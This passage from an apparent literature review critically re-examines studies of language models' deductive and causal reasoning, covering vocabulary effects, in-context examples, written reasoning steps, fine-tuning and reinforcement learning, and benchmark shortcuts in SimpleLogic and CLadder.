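When the puzzles used familiar words, Opus got 97% of the "true" ones and 88% of the "false" ones right. With a failure rate of f = 0.54, the formulas predict scores of 44% and 94% when the puzzles use random characters. Opus scored 45% and 90%. A high failure rate would therefore account for nearly the whole drop, even if Opus reasoned almost as well as it did with familiar words.

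Some calls may have failed because the reasoning models reached their 5,000-token limit, since random strings take up more tokens and the models took about twice as long on them. But looking up a fact shouldn't use 5,000 tokens, so the limit doesn't explain the depth 0 result very well. Errors in the connection to the model, or in how a program handled braces when extracting the label, would affect all depths equally. Possibly Opus also processed the strings as corrupted text and was less likely to label anything true. A count of its failed calls would settle the question. Until then, the 65% shouldn't count as a measure of its reasoning.

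### Fine-tuned models at greater depth

The fine-tuned models give better evidence about depth and vocabulary together. The table shows the average accuracy of BERT, BART, Flan-T5 and Qwen3-1.7B.

| Depth | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar words | 96.2% | 86.1% | 82.1% | 81.8% | 76.2% | 69.8% | 59.3% | 56.5% |
| Random characters | 91.5% | 68.5% | 62.4% | 57.2% | 50.5% | 47.6% | 46.8% | 46.0% |

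Over depths 0 to 3, accuracy fell by an average of 4.7 points per step on problems in familiar words and 10.9 points on problems in random characters. Roy and colleagues interpret this as a sharper loss of reasoning without familiar words. However, much of the fall happens between depth 0, where the answer is always "true", and depth 1, where it can also be "false". On problems in random characters, BART's accuracy was 100% at depth 0 and 52%, 50% and 50% at depths 1 to 3. BART could evidently match the query to a fact but not apply a rule, so its drop in accuracy does not reflect a decline in deductive ability.

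Without depth 0, accuracy still falls faster with random strings (an average of 5.7 points per step) than with familiar words (2.2 points), but Flan-T5 and Qwen3-1.7B account for all of the difference. Over all 12 depths, the two slopes are about the same (3.0 points with random strings and 3.5 with familiar words), because models that have already reached chance at depth 5 cannot fall further.

These results show that the models' training in familiar words transferred poorly to random strings. They are only weak evidence that language models in general need familiar words, because the fine-tuned models saw no other vocabulary in training. Fine-tuning on a mixture of vocabularies would be a fairer test of whether models can learn the rules of deduction separately from the words.

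### Whether encoders reason more robustly

The study's main claim is that encoders are better suited to this kind of reasoning. Unlike an encoder, a decoder reads from left to right, so when the rules are out of order, it may process a rule before the facts needed to apply it. Reasoning models can go back over the puzzle in their written steps, but this takes more time.

The accuracies don't support the claim very well. On puzzles written in familiar words, the four fine-tuned models were within five points of each other, and BERT, the encoder-only model, came last. At depths 8 to 11, which none of them had trained on, BART averaged 63%, Flan-T5 and Qwen3-1.7B 58%, and BERT 57%. With 300 puzzles, the score at a single depth can easily be off by 6 points in either direction.

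Unreadable replies also make the comparison harder. BERT always outputs a label, while the other three models generate text that may not contain one. The published precision and recall figures imply that about 8% of Qwen3-1.7B's replies had no valid label, as did 19% of Flan-T5's replies to the puzzles in random characters. The table shows how much this affects the results and gives the *AUROC*, the probability that a model gives a higher "true" score to a randomly chosen true puzzle than to a randomly chosen false one. A value of 0.5 means the scores don't distinguish true puzzles from false ones, and 1 means they distinguish them perfectly.

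| Model | Type | Familiar: all replies | Familiar: readable replies | Familiar: AUROC | Random: all replies | Random: readable replies | Random: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | Encoder | 71% | 71% | 0.76 | 61% | 61% | 0.60 |
| BART-Base | Encoder and decoder | 74% | 74% | 0.62 | 55% | 55% | 0.53 |
| Flan-T5-Base | Encoder and decoder | 76% | 76% | 0.66 | 54% | 66% | 0.51 |
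| Qwen3-1.7B | Decoder | 73% | 80% | 0.50 | 53% | 57% | 0.60 |

If we count only readable replies, the decoder did best on the test in familiar words and beat BART on the test in random characters. Measured by AUROC, BERT was ahead in familiar words but level with Qwen3-1.7B in random characters.

The reported AUROC of 0.50 for Qwen3-1.7B on puzzles in familiar words is also inconsistent with the model's answers. It got 72% of the "true" puzzles and 75% of the "false" ones right, so the scores that produced those answers must have an AUROC of at least 0.72 × 0.75 = 0.54, and probably nearer 0.74. The reported value was presumably calculated from different scores.

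BERT's one clear advantage is in random characters, where it scored 70%, 60% and 60% at depths 3, 4 and 5, while Qwen3-1.7B scored 47%, 47% and 50%. By depth 3, Qwen3-1.7B labelled only 11% of the "true" puzzles correctly and answered "false" to almost everything. This gap is too large to be sampling error, but one small decoder can't show how decoders perform in general. Qwen3-1.7B is also about 15 times the size of BERT, and Roy and colleagues trained both with the same settings. GPT-5, which they assume is a decoder, outscored every encoder in the study.

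Roy and colleagues also treated the changes in the fine-tuned models' internal activations during a proof as a path and measured its *curvature*, or how it bends. They argue that if the curvature is similar at different depths, the model is applying the same internal operation at each step. At depths 6 to 11, the similarity was highest and most stable in BERT, followed by Flan-T5 and BART, and it declined most in Qwen3-1.7B.

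Stable curvature doesn't show that BERT was reasoning, because a model that repeated the same useless operation at every depth would also produce it. Over the same depths, BERT's accuracy fell from 80% to 53% when the problems were written in familiar words, and was between 50% and 54% when they were written in random characters.

Their efficiency argument for small models is only partly convincing. They divide accuracy by running time, which was an estimated 90.6 hours for GPT-5 and 0.1 for BART. This gives GPT-5 1.1 points per hour and BART 640. By this measure, a program that always prints "true" would beat both, because it scores at least 50% in almost no time. A fast model that scores 60% is little use to someone who needs correct answers at depth 11.

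### Whether chaining rules is causal reasoning

Roy and colleagues define causal reasoning as working out "how individual facts or conditions combine to produce an overall outcome". This definition is broad enough to include calculating someone's income tax. Their narrower argument, that following a causal chain requires deduction, is sound, but it makes deduction only one part of causal reasoning.

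We can still treat a SimpleLogic problem as a structural causal model without chance factors, as long as its rules don't form a cycle. Each adjective is a variable that is true if it is a stated fact or if all the conditions of a rule that implies it hold, and false otherwise. Each query is about the value of one variable, never about an intervention.

A small addition to SimpleLogic would test whether models distinguish observations from interventions. Suppose kindness makes people helpful, nothing else does, and we don't know whether Batman is kind. If we learn that he isn't helpful, we can conclude that he isn't kind, but if somebody stops him from helping, we learn nothing about his kindness. The candy-party puzzle already contains such interventions, on its guests' happiness, but it used a single graph. SimpleLogic's generator could produce them at any depth and in any vocabulary. A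 model that treated "isn't helpful" and "is prevented from helping" alike would get one of the two questions wrong, however well it chained the rules.

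## What examples in the prompt, written steps and further training each add

Roy and colleagues conclude that in-context learning can't support causal reasoning, but they mix up the help a model gets from solved examples in the prompt with the help it gets from writing out steps. Examples can show the model what sort of answer to give and perhaps how to find it. Written steps let it record an intermediate result, such as "Batman is helpful", and use it later. In Roy and colleagues' test, GPT-4.1 had five solved examples but no room to write out steps, while GPT-5 solved nearly every puzzle with written steps and no examples. Further training changes the model's weights, so it may apply a method without being shown it in the prompt.

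### What solved examples convey

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested whether models work out a task from the examples in the prompt. They gave six models, the largest of which was GPT-3, 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions, including COPA, with 16 examples in each prompt. Replacing the correct answers in the examples with random ones lowered accuracy by only 0 to 5 percentage points for nearly all the models.

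Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example questions with unrelated sentences reduced most models' scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the answers with random English words reduced scores by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the answer directly. The examples evidently helped mainly by showing what the questions looked like and which answers were allowed.

This result doesn't extend to tasks where a model has to learn an unfamiliar rule, because it can't learn the rule from random answers. GPT-3 could already tell a positive review from a negative one, so it didn't need the examples to teach it the difference. The examples also contained no written steps, and adding those made a large difference to GPT-3 in Zečević and colleagues' small test on causal chains.

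In 2023, Abulhair Saparov and colleagues showed four language models some simple proofs, written out in full, and then asked for more complex ones. The models could combine rules of deduction that the examples had shown separately, but they had difficulty with proofs longer than those in the prompt. For proof by contradiction and proof by cases, they needed to see an example of the same type.

*Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training* (Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) compares models' accuracy on causal chains of different lengths. The models read statements such as "Y causes X. Z causes Y." and answered only yes or no when asked whether one variable causes another. The table shows accuracy on chains told backwards, from effect to cause, with and without eight solved examples.

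| Variables in the chain | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro, no examples | 61% | 59% | 66% | 62% |
| Gemini Pro, eight examples | 95% | 87% | 77% | 71% |
| Phi-3-mini, no examples | 80% | 69% | 73% | 69% |
| Phi-3-mini, eight examples | 93% | 89% | 75% | 75% |
| GPT-4, no examples | 97% | 99% | 98% | 92% |
| GPT-4, eight examples | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |

Gemini Pro gained 34 points on the shortest chains and 9 on the longest. If the examples had only taught it the answer format, we would expect similar gains at every length. The content of the examples may explain the difference. Four of the eight have the answer "yes", and in three of those the link is stated outright in the text. Only one requires chaining two links. The examples therefore mostly show a model how to get the direction of a single arrow right. In a chain of three variables, two of the three possible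 pairs are neighbours, but in a chain of six only five of the 15 are. If the test drew its questions evenly from all pairs, the examples would help much less on longer chains.

Examples in the prompt can also lower a model's accuracy. On forward chains of 7 to 15 variables, they raised Gemini Pro's average accuracy from 64% to 73%, left GPT-4's at 91%, and lowered Phi-3-mini's from 87% to 77%.

All three models date from 2023 or 2024. In tests on newer models, the gain from examples has ranged from about half a point, in Roy and colleagues' study, to very large, in GPT-4o's estimates about parts of the candy-party graph. In Yu and Zhou's Caliper study, examples lowered some models' accuracy. Roy and colleagues' examples had little to add because the prompt already stated the task clearly and the examples held only labels.

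### Why room to write matters

Nearly all the models in this literature are *transformers*, which pass every token through a fixed stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer processes all the tokens in parallel, as one step of computation. A model that must answer with its first token therefore gets the same number of steps for a puzzle of depth 2 as for one of depth 200.

In theorems published in 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that without written steps, a transformer can solve only problems that can be solved in a fixed number of highly parallel rounds of computation. Deciding what follows from if-then rules with several conditions, as in SimpleLogic, is among the hardest problems a computer can solve in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size). Most computer scientists believe that no fixed number of parallel rounds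 is enough for such problems. If they are right, for every transformer there are SimpleLogic puzzles too big for it to answer in one token.

Written steps remove this limit because each token the model writes becomes part of its input. After the model writes "Batman is helpful", the next pass through the layers can use that conclusion. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that if the number of written steps can grow polynomially with input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time. Their proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

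The theorems concern puzzles of unlimited size, so they don't predict the depth at which a particular model should fail. Some long chains also need few rounds. In a straight chain, the first round can join neighbouring links into two-step links, the second can join those into four-step links, and six rounds cover 64 steps. A network with a few dozen layers could in principle do this without writing out any steps, so Islam and colleagues' results on 64-step chains don't contradict the theory, though some of their models probably just answered "True". Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for rules with several conditions, where each condition may need its own proof.

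GPT-4.1 answered these harder puzzles without writing out any steps, and its accuracy fell to near chance. We would expect this from a model with a limited number of rounds, whatever examples it had seen. The result is evidence that models can't solve deep puzzles without written steps, but hardly evidence against in-context learning, which is usually defined to include writing out steps in response to a prompt.

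GPT-5's success doesn't measure the value of written steps either, because GPT-5 differs from GPT-4.1 in many other ways. Clarke and colleagues made a better comparison by testing one model, GPT-5.5, on new CLadder questions with reasoning on and off. Switching it on raised accuracy by 13 points.

### A test in which written steps seemed to hurt

Ikramullah, Majeed and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *When Reasoning Collapses*, a two-page student abstract at the AAAI conference. They asked five models for a label alone or for reasoning followed by a label, using questions from ProofWriter and from CLUTRR, a set of puzzles about family relations. These are the ProofWriter results for two of the models.

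| Depth | GPT-5, label only | GPT-5, with reasoning | Llama-3.1-8B, label only | Llama-3.1-8B, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 80% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 90% | 0% | 40% | 50% |
| 5 | 80% | 0% | 60% | 50% |

Reasoning raised GPT-5's score on CLUTRR by 10 points at depth 2, but the benefit disappeared beyond depth 3. Ikramullah and colleagues conclude that reasoning prompts help a little on shallow problems and fail on deeper ones.

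The scores can't support this. ProofWriter has two or three possible labels, depending on the version, so guessing should get at least a third of the answers right. A score of 0% is much more likely to mean that the scoring program failed to extract the model's answers than that the model consistently chose wrong labels. The researchers reduced each reply to a single label, which is easier with a one-word reply than with a page of reasoning that mentions both "true" and "false". DeepSeek-32B and GLM-4.5-Air scored 0% at all four of these depths with both prompts, which also suggests a scoring problem.

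The two prompts may also differ less than they appear to. GPT-5 normally writes hidden reasoning steps before its visible answer, and asking for only a label doesn't stop it, so its 90% at depth 4 may be a score with written steps. The sample is also small, with 100 questions per data set spread over five depths. GPT-5's label-only accuracy rises from 60% at depth 2 to 90% at depth 4, which may be due to chance, since deeper puzzles are unlikely to be easier.

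### Whether the later steps still matter

A model can write correct steps and yet not use them. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for this in three open models with 6.7 to 9 billion parameters. They took a correct chain of steps, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it, and measured how far the model's confidence in the right answer fell. Their measure is

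100 × (M_clean − M_corrupt) / |M_clean|

where M is the margin between the model's score for the right answer and its score for the best wrong one, adjusted for how widely the model's scores usually vary. A value of 100 means that the error wiped out the whole margin. A value near 0 means the model didn't need the step, and a negative value means it became more confident after the error.

On grade-school maths, errors removed 96% to 97% of the margin for Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and 61% for Gemma-2-9B. On PrOntoQA, logic puzzles with rules such as "Every wumpus is a zumpus", errors removed 21% of the margin for Llama and 84% for DeepSeek, but increased it by 52% for Gemma. Gemma got 99% of these puzzles right, so it was evidently not depending on the steps in the intended way. Its margin may have grown because the errors included negations such as "No wumpus is a zumpus", which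 could push the model towards the right answer when that answer is "False", as in the printed puzzle.

Ye and colleagues also report a "reasoning horizon", the step at which an error does the most damage, 70% to 85% of the way through the chain. They say that later steps contribute little or even interfere.

| Task | Steps in the chain | Llama | DeepSeek | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 8 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
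| Matching brackets | 12 | 11 | 11 | 9 |
| Logic puzzles | 16 | 16 | 16 | 11 |

Their own results range more widely, from 63% to 100%. On the logic puzzles, which most resemble the deduction tests in this literature, the last step mattered most for two of the three models. The researchers acknowledge that deleting everything after the error also makes the measure harder to interpret. If the error is in step 7 of 8, the six correct steps before it may already be enough to finish the problem, so a late step can look useless even if the model would normally read it. Replacing one step and keeping the rest would separate these cases.

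The models also appear to have read prepared steps instead of writing their own, since they could output only 10 tokens on two of the tasks and 30 on the third. These results therefore provide little evidence about how much a large reasoning model relies on steps it wrote itself.

### Training on short chains

Vashishtha and colleagues used the causal-chain task mainly to test the effect of training. They trained a network with 67 million parameters from scratch on about 175,000 examples, so it started with no knowledge of causes or of English. Each example contained the arrows in a chain of three to six randomly named variables, a question about whether one variable causes another, and the answer. One version was trained only on forward chains, such as X → Y → Z. Another was also trained on chains in which each arrow had a 50% chance of pointing the other way. The table compares both with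 GPT-4, which was given no examples and answered with only a label.

| Test | Trained on forward chains | Trained on both kinds | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward chain, 7 variables | 96% | 99% | 95% |
| Forward chain, 15 variables | 79% | 78% | 89% |
| Chain with random directions, 15 variables | 55% | 71% | 86% |
| Fully reversed chain, 6 variables | 20% | 98% | 92% |
| Branching graph, 12 variables | 62% | 68% | 86% |
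| Forward chain, 3 variables with long names | 90% | 51% | 100% |

The network trained on forward chains did well on chains more than twice as long as any in its training data, but it scored only 20% on reversed chains. This suggests it may have learned a simple rule: of any two variables, the one mentioned first is the cause. That rule would score 100% on forward chains of any length. In a reversed chain, such as "Y causes X. Z causes Y.", it is right only about the first two variables mentioned, which is one pair in 15 for a chain of six variables. GPT-4o's errors on backward stories fit the same rule. Adding reversed arrows to the training data made the rule unreliable, and the network learned a better method.

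The size of the improvement is harder to judge, because a longer chain doesn't always mean a deeper question. In the printed examples of 15-variable tests, the question is about the first two variables, and the first sentence answers it. When directions are random, the longest run of arrows pointing the same way in a 15-variable chain averages only about four, so these chains allow hardly any deep questions. Vashishtha and colleagues describe reversed chains as absent from the training data, but by their own count, one of their two mixed training sets contains about 12,000 of them.

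The last row of the table tests wording by using longer names. The training names had one to three characters. When names had eight to ten, the network trained on both kinds of chain fell to chance, even on chains of three. The drop seems to depend on how the network tracks word positions. A version without explicit position information scored 100% on the same test but only 66% on forward chains of 15, and none of the small networks handled every change.

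The researchers also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same kind of data and tested it on Corr2Cause, which it had not trained on. Its F1 score rose from 18, about what coin flips would give, to 37, above the 29 that GPT-4 had scored in 2023. They used other training data to teach it *d-separation*, the rule for reading off a graph which variables are independent once we know certain others. This raised its accuracy on CLEAR's yes-or-no questions about that rule from 60% to 70%. All the published CLEAR scores are consistent with a test of only 30 questions, in which case the model answered three more correctly.

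### Rewarding the right number

In *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, Chen, Chen and Lu (2026) trained a much larger model, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from the DeepSeek-R1 family. They built training questions the same way as CaLM's mathematical questions, on graphs of up to ten variables with real, shuffled or meaningless names. Each answer is a probability to four decimal places, usually with a yes or no.

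Training always began with a short stage in which the model imitated correct written solutions. The researchers then compared five ways to continue training, each using 3,500 questions or pairs of solutions. The simplest was more imitation, and the most successful was GRPO, a form of *reinforcement learning*. In GRPO, the model writes a group of solutions to each question, a program checks the final answers, and training makes solutions with above-average rewards more likely. The model gets only the reward at this stage, with no worked solutions to imitate.

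| | CaLM | Reworded, with the type of effect not named | Two useless facts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the short first stage | 51.0% | 33.9% | 50.1% |
| More imitation | 70.2% | 39.5% | 66.3% |
| GRPO | 93.5% | about 91% | 92.0% |

The model had scored 27.2% on CaLM before any of this training. OpenAI's o3, from 2025, scored 55.4%, and the full-size DeepSeek-R1 scored 57.0%. More imitation training improved accuracy on questions like those in training, but most of the gain was lost when the question no longer named the quantity to calculate, whereas with GRPO nearly all of it remained.

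The comparison with o3 is less impressive than it looks, because part of what the model learned was the data set's conventions. In one printed question, appearance is "high" with probability 43.58% when traffic congestion is low and 5.11% when it is high. The question is whether, for cases with low congestion, high congestion would have made high appearance more likely. The answer is clearly no, but the official answer is yes, with a value of 0.3847. The formula subtracts the hypothetical case from the actual one, so the result has the wrong sign for this question.

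The template for these questions, which concern the effect of treatment on the treated, appears to have this problem throughout. The three strongest untrained models scored 22% to 32% on them, compared with 74% to 84% on average treatment effects. GRPO reached 90%. DeepSeek-R1 reworded the printed question to ask whether the probability would be *reduced*, which makes the official answer correct. It scored eight points higher on the reworded questions than on the originals, while the trained models mostly scored lower.

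This convention can't explain the whole gap, because o3's overall score would have risen by only about eight points if it had done as well on these questions as on average treatment effects. Questions about the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency may have a similar problem. The 14B model went from 1% to 79% on necessity in the short first stage alone, which suggests that it had mainly misunderstood what was being asked. Giving o3 a few solved examples might have cleared up the same misunderstanding, and would have made the comparison fairer.

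Of three other tests, GRPO helped most on CLadder, the one closest to the training data. It raised the model's score from 57.7% to 71.9% on CLadder, from 43.3% to 47.2% on CLEAR, and from 80.3% to 80.5% on one version of Chi and colleagues' news questions. The test graphs had at most eight variables, fewer than the largest in training, so the study also doesn't show whether the skill extends to greater depth.

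Names also mattered in training. A version trained only on questions with meaningful names scored 89.1% on CaLM but 52.7% when the questions were reworded and no longer named the type of effect. Chen and colleagues infer that meaningless names discourage reliance on superficial cues. That is plausible, but a version trained with the usual mix of names and no reward for its reasoning format also dropped to 65.1% on the reworded questions. Some of the difference may therefore arise because scores on that test are sensitive to any change in training.

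### Training on programs

Astorga and colleagues also used CauSim, their generator that writes causal models as Python programs, to produce training data. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from 2024, on programs with nonsense variable names. The model answered questions about interventions and counterfactuals, and the researchers checked its answers by running the programs, then fine-tuned it on its own correct solutions. They started with programs of two variables and moved on to four, six and eight.

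Accuracy on new nonsense programs with one to ten variables rose from 14.7% to 39.2%, and accuracy on programs about medicine rose from 18.3% to 31.1%. The next table shows a harder transfer test, on medical systems described in ordinary language. The model has to get every requested variable right.

| Variables | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31% | 23% | 10% | 8% | 9% | 2% |
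| Trained on nonsense descriptions | 38% | 31% | 23% | 15% | 14% | 9% |
| Trained on nonsense programs | 54% | 40% | 31% | 24% | 23% | 16% |
| Programs, then descriptions | 50% | 41% | 29% | 31% | 31% | 21% |

Training on programs helped more with prose than training on prose did. The gain also carried over to ten variables, two more than the model had trained on. The ten-variable result isn't quite a test of depth, because some of the systems are stars, in which every other variable points directly at one outcome. The trained model also fails on nearly half of the one-variable systems, which is strange. If it made such mistakes independently for each variable, it would get all ten right only about 0.2% of the time (0.54 to the tenth power). Many failures must have affected whole answers, perhaps through misread instructions or values in the wrong format.

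Training made the model answer correctly more often but did little to widen the range of questions it could answer. On a version of the Asia graph, its accuracy on the first attempt rose from 4.0% to 15.5%, while the share of questions it got right at least once in several attempts rose only from 22.0% to 23.5%. This is not surprising, because the researchers trained the model only on solutions it had already produced.

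The variety of the training programs mattered, as it did for the small networks that learned from chains. Astorga and colleagues also trained the model on randomly generated programs whose variables all followed one type of rule, either OR or exclusive OR. On counterfactual questions from four outside sources, training on these programs raised average accuracy from 10.8% to 11% or 12%, while training on programs written by a language model raised it to 18.2%.

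GPT-5.5 scored 44.7% on the nonsense programs and 60.9% on the medical ones. The first figure is oddly low for a leading 2026 model, given that the programs have at most ten variables. The comparison didn't equalise how much reasoning each model could do, so it is a poor guide to what GPT-5.5 can achieve. Astorga and colleagues also say that higher accuracy doesn't prove their own model has learned causal mechanisms.

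### Separating the three

To measure what examples and written steps each contribute, researchers need to give one model the same questions in four conditions.

| | Label only | Room for written steps |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | a | b |
| Solved examples | c | d |

Let a be a model's accuracy with neither examples nor written steps, b its accuracy with steps alone, c with examples alone, and d with both. Steps alone add b − a, examples alone add c − a, and the extra gain or loss from combining them is d − b − c + a. In their 2023 test with family relations, Tang and colleagues measured all of these except c, and GPT-4 did best on familiar names when it had both examples and steps. Without c, we can't tell from their results whether the examples would also have helped a model that answered directly, or whether they helped only by showing it how to write a proof.

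Researchers should use a model whose reasoning they can switch off completely, since a model asked for a short answer may still reason in hidden steps. The examples in the right-hand column should include proofs, because examples with only labels would encourage the model to skip its own proof. A third row, with random answers in the examples as in Min and colleagues' test, would show how much of the gain comes from format alone. The examples should all be shallow, and the test questions should range from shallow to deep. Researchers should allow enough tokens for the longest proof and count unreadable replies separately.

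Such a test needs many questions. When accuracy is near 50%, the standard error of the combined effect is about 1/√n for n questions per cell, assuming the cells are independent. With the 300 puzzles per depth that Roy and colleagues used, the standard error would be almost six percentage points. Reducing it to two points would take 2,500 questions per cell. Testing an open model in every cell before and after fine-tuning would add training as the third factor and show whether it replaces the examples, the written steps or neither.

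## How a high score can arise without causal reasoning

A *shortcut* is a surface pattern that lets a model find the correct answer without the reasoning a test is supposed to measure. Using a program to generate new questions prevents a model from relying on remembered answers. But the same program writes every question, so a pattern in one batch will probably recur in the next, and a model that has seen enough batches can learn it.

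### Statistical patterns in logic puzzles

Zhang and colleagues found an early example in SimpleLogic, their own class of if-then puzzles. They generated the puzzles with two programs. The "rules first" program picks facts and rules at random, then works out whether the query follows. The "answers first" program sets which statements will be true, then picks rules that fit. Both programs can produce any puzzle in the class, so a model that had learned deduction should do well on puzzles from either one. The researchers trained one copy of the encoder model BERT on each program's puzzles.

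| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

Zhang and colleagues showed that BERT was large enough for the task by setting its weights by hand, which gave a version that solved every puzzle up to depth 10. Training did not produce the same solution. Training on both kinds of puzzle together didn't help much either. The resulting model did very well on both kinds, but its accuracy at depth 6 fell to 55% when the researchers slightly changed the program that generates puzzles by choosing the answers first, so that true statements had more alternative proofs.

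One pattern BERT had picked up was that puzzles with more rules are more often true, because an extra rule can complete a proof but can never undo one. Among rules-first puzzles, about half of those with 38 rules were true, compared with 93% of those with 80. The number of facts and the average number of conditions per rule also help predict whether a puzzle is true. For one combination of all three features, 99% of the puzzles were true.

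Zhang and colleagues then built a training set in which true and false puzzles were equally common at each number of rules up to 80. This raised accuracy on answers-first puzzles of depth 6 from 57% to 68%, so the number of rules explains only part of the failure. Removing more patterns requires many more puzzles. For the combination above, they would have to generate at least 5.5 times as many to balance the number of facts alone, and 56 times as many to balance all three features.

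The conclusion that BERT had not learned to reason is too broad for short proofs, since the copy trained on rules-first puzzles scored at least 96% on the other kind up to depth 3. That copy may have learned a method that works for a few steps and relied on statistical patterns beyond that. BERT was also trained on hundreds of thousands of puzzles from one program. A model that wasn't trained on a program's puzzles has had little chance to learn their quirks, so whether current models can exploit such quirks depends largely on their training data.

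### What a random forest can do with CLadder

Clarke and colleagues read CLadder's code and found three patterns that could let a model answer correctly without causal reasoning. First, in the easier version of the data, the effects in each of the 37 meaningful stories never change direction, so the story often gives away the answer. The harder version reverses the directions. Second, in some graphs, one variable can't affect another whatever the numbers are. Third, the answer to a collider-bias question depends only on whether it asks if X affects Y or if X does *not* affect Y.

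They then trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on the answer. Its inputs were the question's length, its first, second and last probabilities, a few products and comparisons of those probabilities, and whether it contained phrases such as "increase" or "less likely". The random forest had no representation of the causal graph. The table compares its accuracy on new CLadder questions with that of two language models. OLMo-3.1-32B is an open model that Clarke and colleagues consider unlikely to have been trained on CLadder.

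| Query type | Random forest | OLMo-3.1-32B | GPT-5.5, direct answer | GPT-5.5, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average treatment effect | 96.8% | 97.3% | 96.2% | 99.6% |
| Effect on the treated | 99.0% | 47.5% | 81.6% | 88.6% |
| Collider bias | 100% | 50.0% | 56.9% | 94.5% |
| Marginal probability | 93.8% | 54.5% | 82.8% | 98.9% |
| Explaining away | 92.2% | 70.1% | 97.4% | 98.3% |
| Correlation | 90.4% | 53.2% | 70.5% | 94.2% |
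| Natural indirect effect | 81.5% | 60.2% | 79.0% | 93.3% |
| Natural direct effect | 81.2% | 70.7% | 80.2% | 89.6% |
| Back-door adjustment | 62.2% | 51.4% | 82.4% | 92.4% |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 48.6% | 63.2% | 70.1% | 94.0% |
| All | 86.8% | 63.9% | 81.4% | 94.7% |

For average treatment effects, the forest mostly needs to compare the first two probabilities and check whether the question is about an increase or a decrease. Clarke and colleagues call this a shortcut, but it is also the correct method when the cause and the outcome have no common cause. The difference between the chance of the outcome with the cause and without it is then the average treatment effect. OLMo's 97.3% shows that a model can make this comparison without having seen CLadder. The comparison gives the wrong answer only in questions like the hospital example, where severity reverses the sign. A high score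 on these questions is therefore informative about causal reasoning only if enough of them are confounded in that way.

Clarke and colleagues think leading models most likely score high because they learned CLadder's patterns from exposure to its data. Their results by query type don't fit this explanation very well. The collider-bias pattern is the easiest to learn, and the forest gets all of those questions right, yet GPT-5.5 scored 56.9% on them when it answered directly. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 69.7% even with reasoning. On deterministic counterfactuals, the forest found no usable pattern, but GPT-5.5 scored 94.0% with reasoning.

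The overall scores also limit how closely GPT-5.5 can resemble the forest. The forest missed 13.2% of the questions, and GPT-5.5 with reasoning missed 5.3%. Even if all of GPT-5.5's errors were on questions the forest also missed, GPT-5.5 still answered about 60% of the questions the forest got wrong correctly.

A model could still be using subtler patterns than the forest can represent. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned four open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on CLadder's public data. The models started between 52% and 64%, and after 16,000 examples all of them scored above 94% on newly generated questions. The researchers interpret the similar rate of improvement in small and large models as a sign of superficial learning. That is plausible, but models of different sizes would also improve together if they were learning a correct method simple enough for the smallest one. The result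 does show that a 3-billion-parameter model can score 94% after training on the generator's output.

### Deleting what the answer depends on

If a model reasons from the information in a question, removing that information should lower its accuracy. Clarke and colleagues deleted the background statement and the description of the causal graph, separately and together, and accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points across five leading models.

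They argue that a formal reasoner can't solve a question without the graph, but a reader can often reconstruct it. The alarm-clock question gives the chance that the wife sets her alarm for each thing her husband might do, and the chance of ringing for each combination of the two. Those probabilities almost state which way the arrows point. Familiar variable names also help. A more demanding test would still describe the graph but change its arrows. In the hospital example, if the drug influenced severity rather than severity influencing the drug, the drug's total effect on long stays would be +20 points instead of −10, with every number in the question unchanged. A model that ignores the graph would get one of the two versions wrong.

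The researchers then deleted the first probability, the second, or all of the numerical information. Models still scored 61% to 71%. Clarke and colleagues expected 50% in all three cases, because the remaining text isn't enough to calculate the answer.

But 50% is the wrong baseline when one number remains. Suppose the question is which of two probabilities is larger, and both are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If the remaining one is 0.8, the missing one is smaller 80% of the time, so a guesser who says so is right 80% of the time. In general, the best guess is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger, when the remaining number is p. Averaged over all values of p, this gives

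∫₀¹ max(p, 1 − p) dp = 3/4

An ideal guesser would therefore score 75%, more than any of the models scored. This figure is only an illustration, because CLadder's numbers aren't uniform or independent and many of its questions contain more than two numbers. Deterministic counterfactuals, about a tenth of the set, have no probabilities to delete, so they stay intact.

Without the numbers, the right baseline is 50% for any question whose answer depends on them. (Collider-bias questions don't, but they make up only 4% of the set and would raise the expected score to about 52%.) Accuracy clearly above that level must come from something else, most likely the stories. Yang and colleagues had warned in 2024 that a model might answer CLadder's questions from stored knowledge of which way an effect goes, even if told to imagine a self-contained world.

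This is a weakness in the test, but it doesn't show how models answer complete questions. A person asked a yes-or-no question about smoking and lung disease without any figures would also go by what is plausible, but might calculate the answer if given the figures. The deletion tests show that models can use other clues when the numbers are missing. To show that models prefer those clues, a tester would have to leave the numbers in and make them contradict the story.

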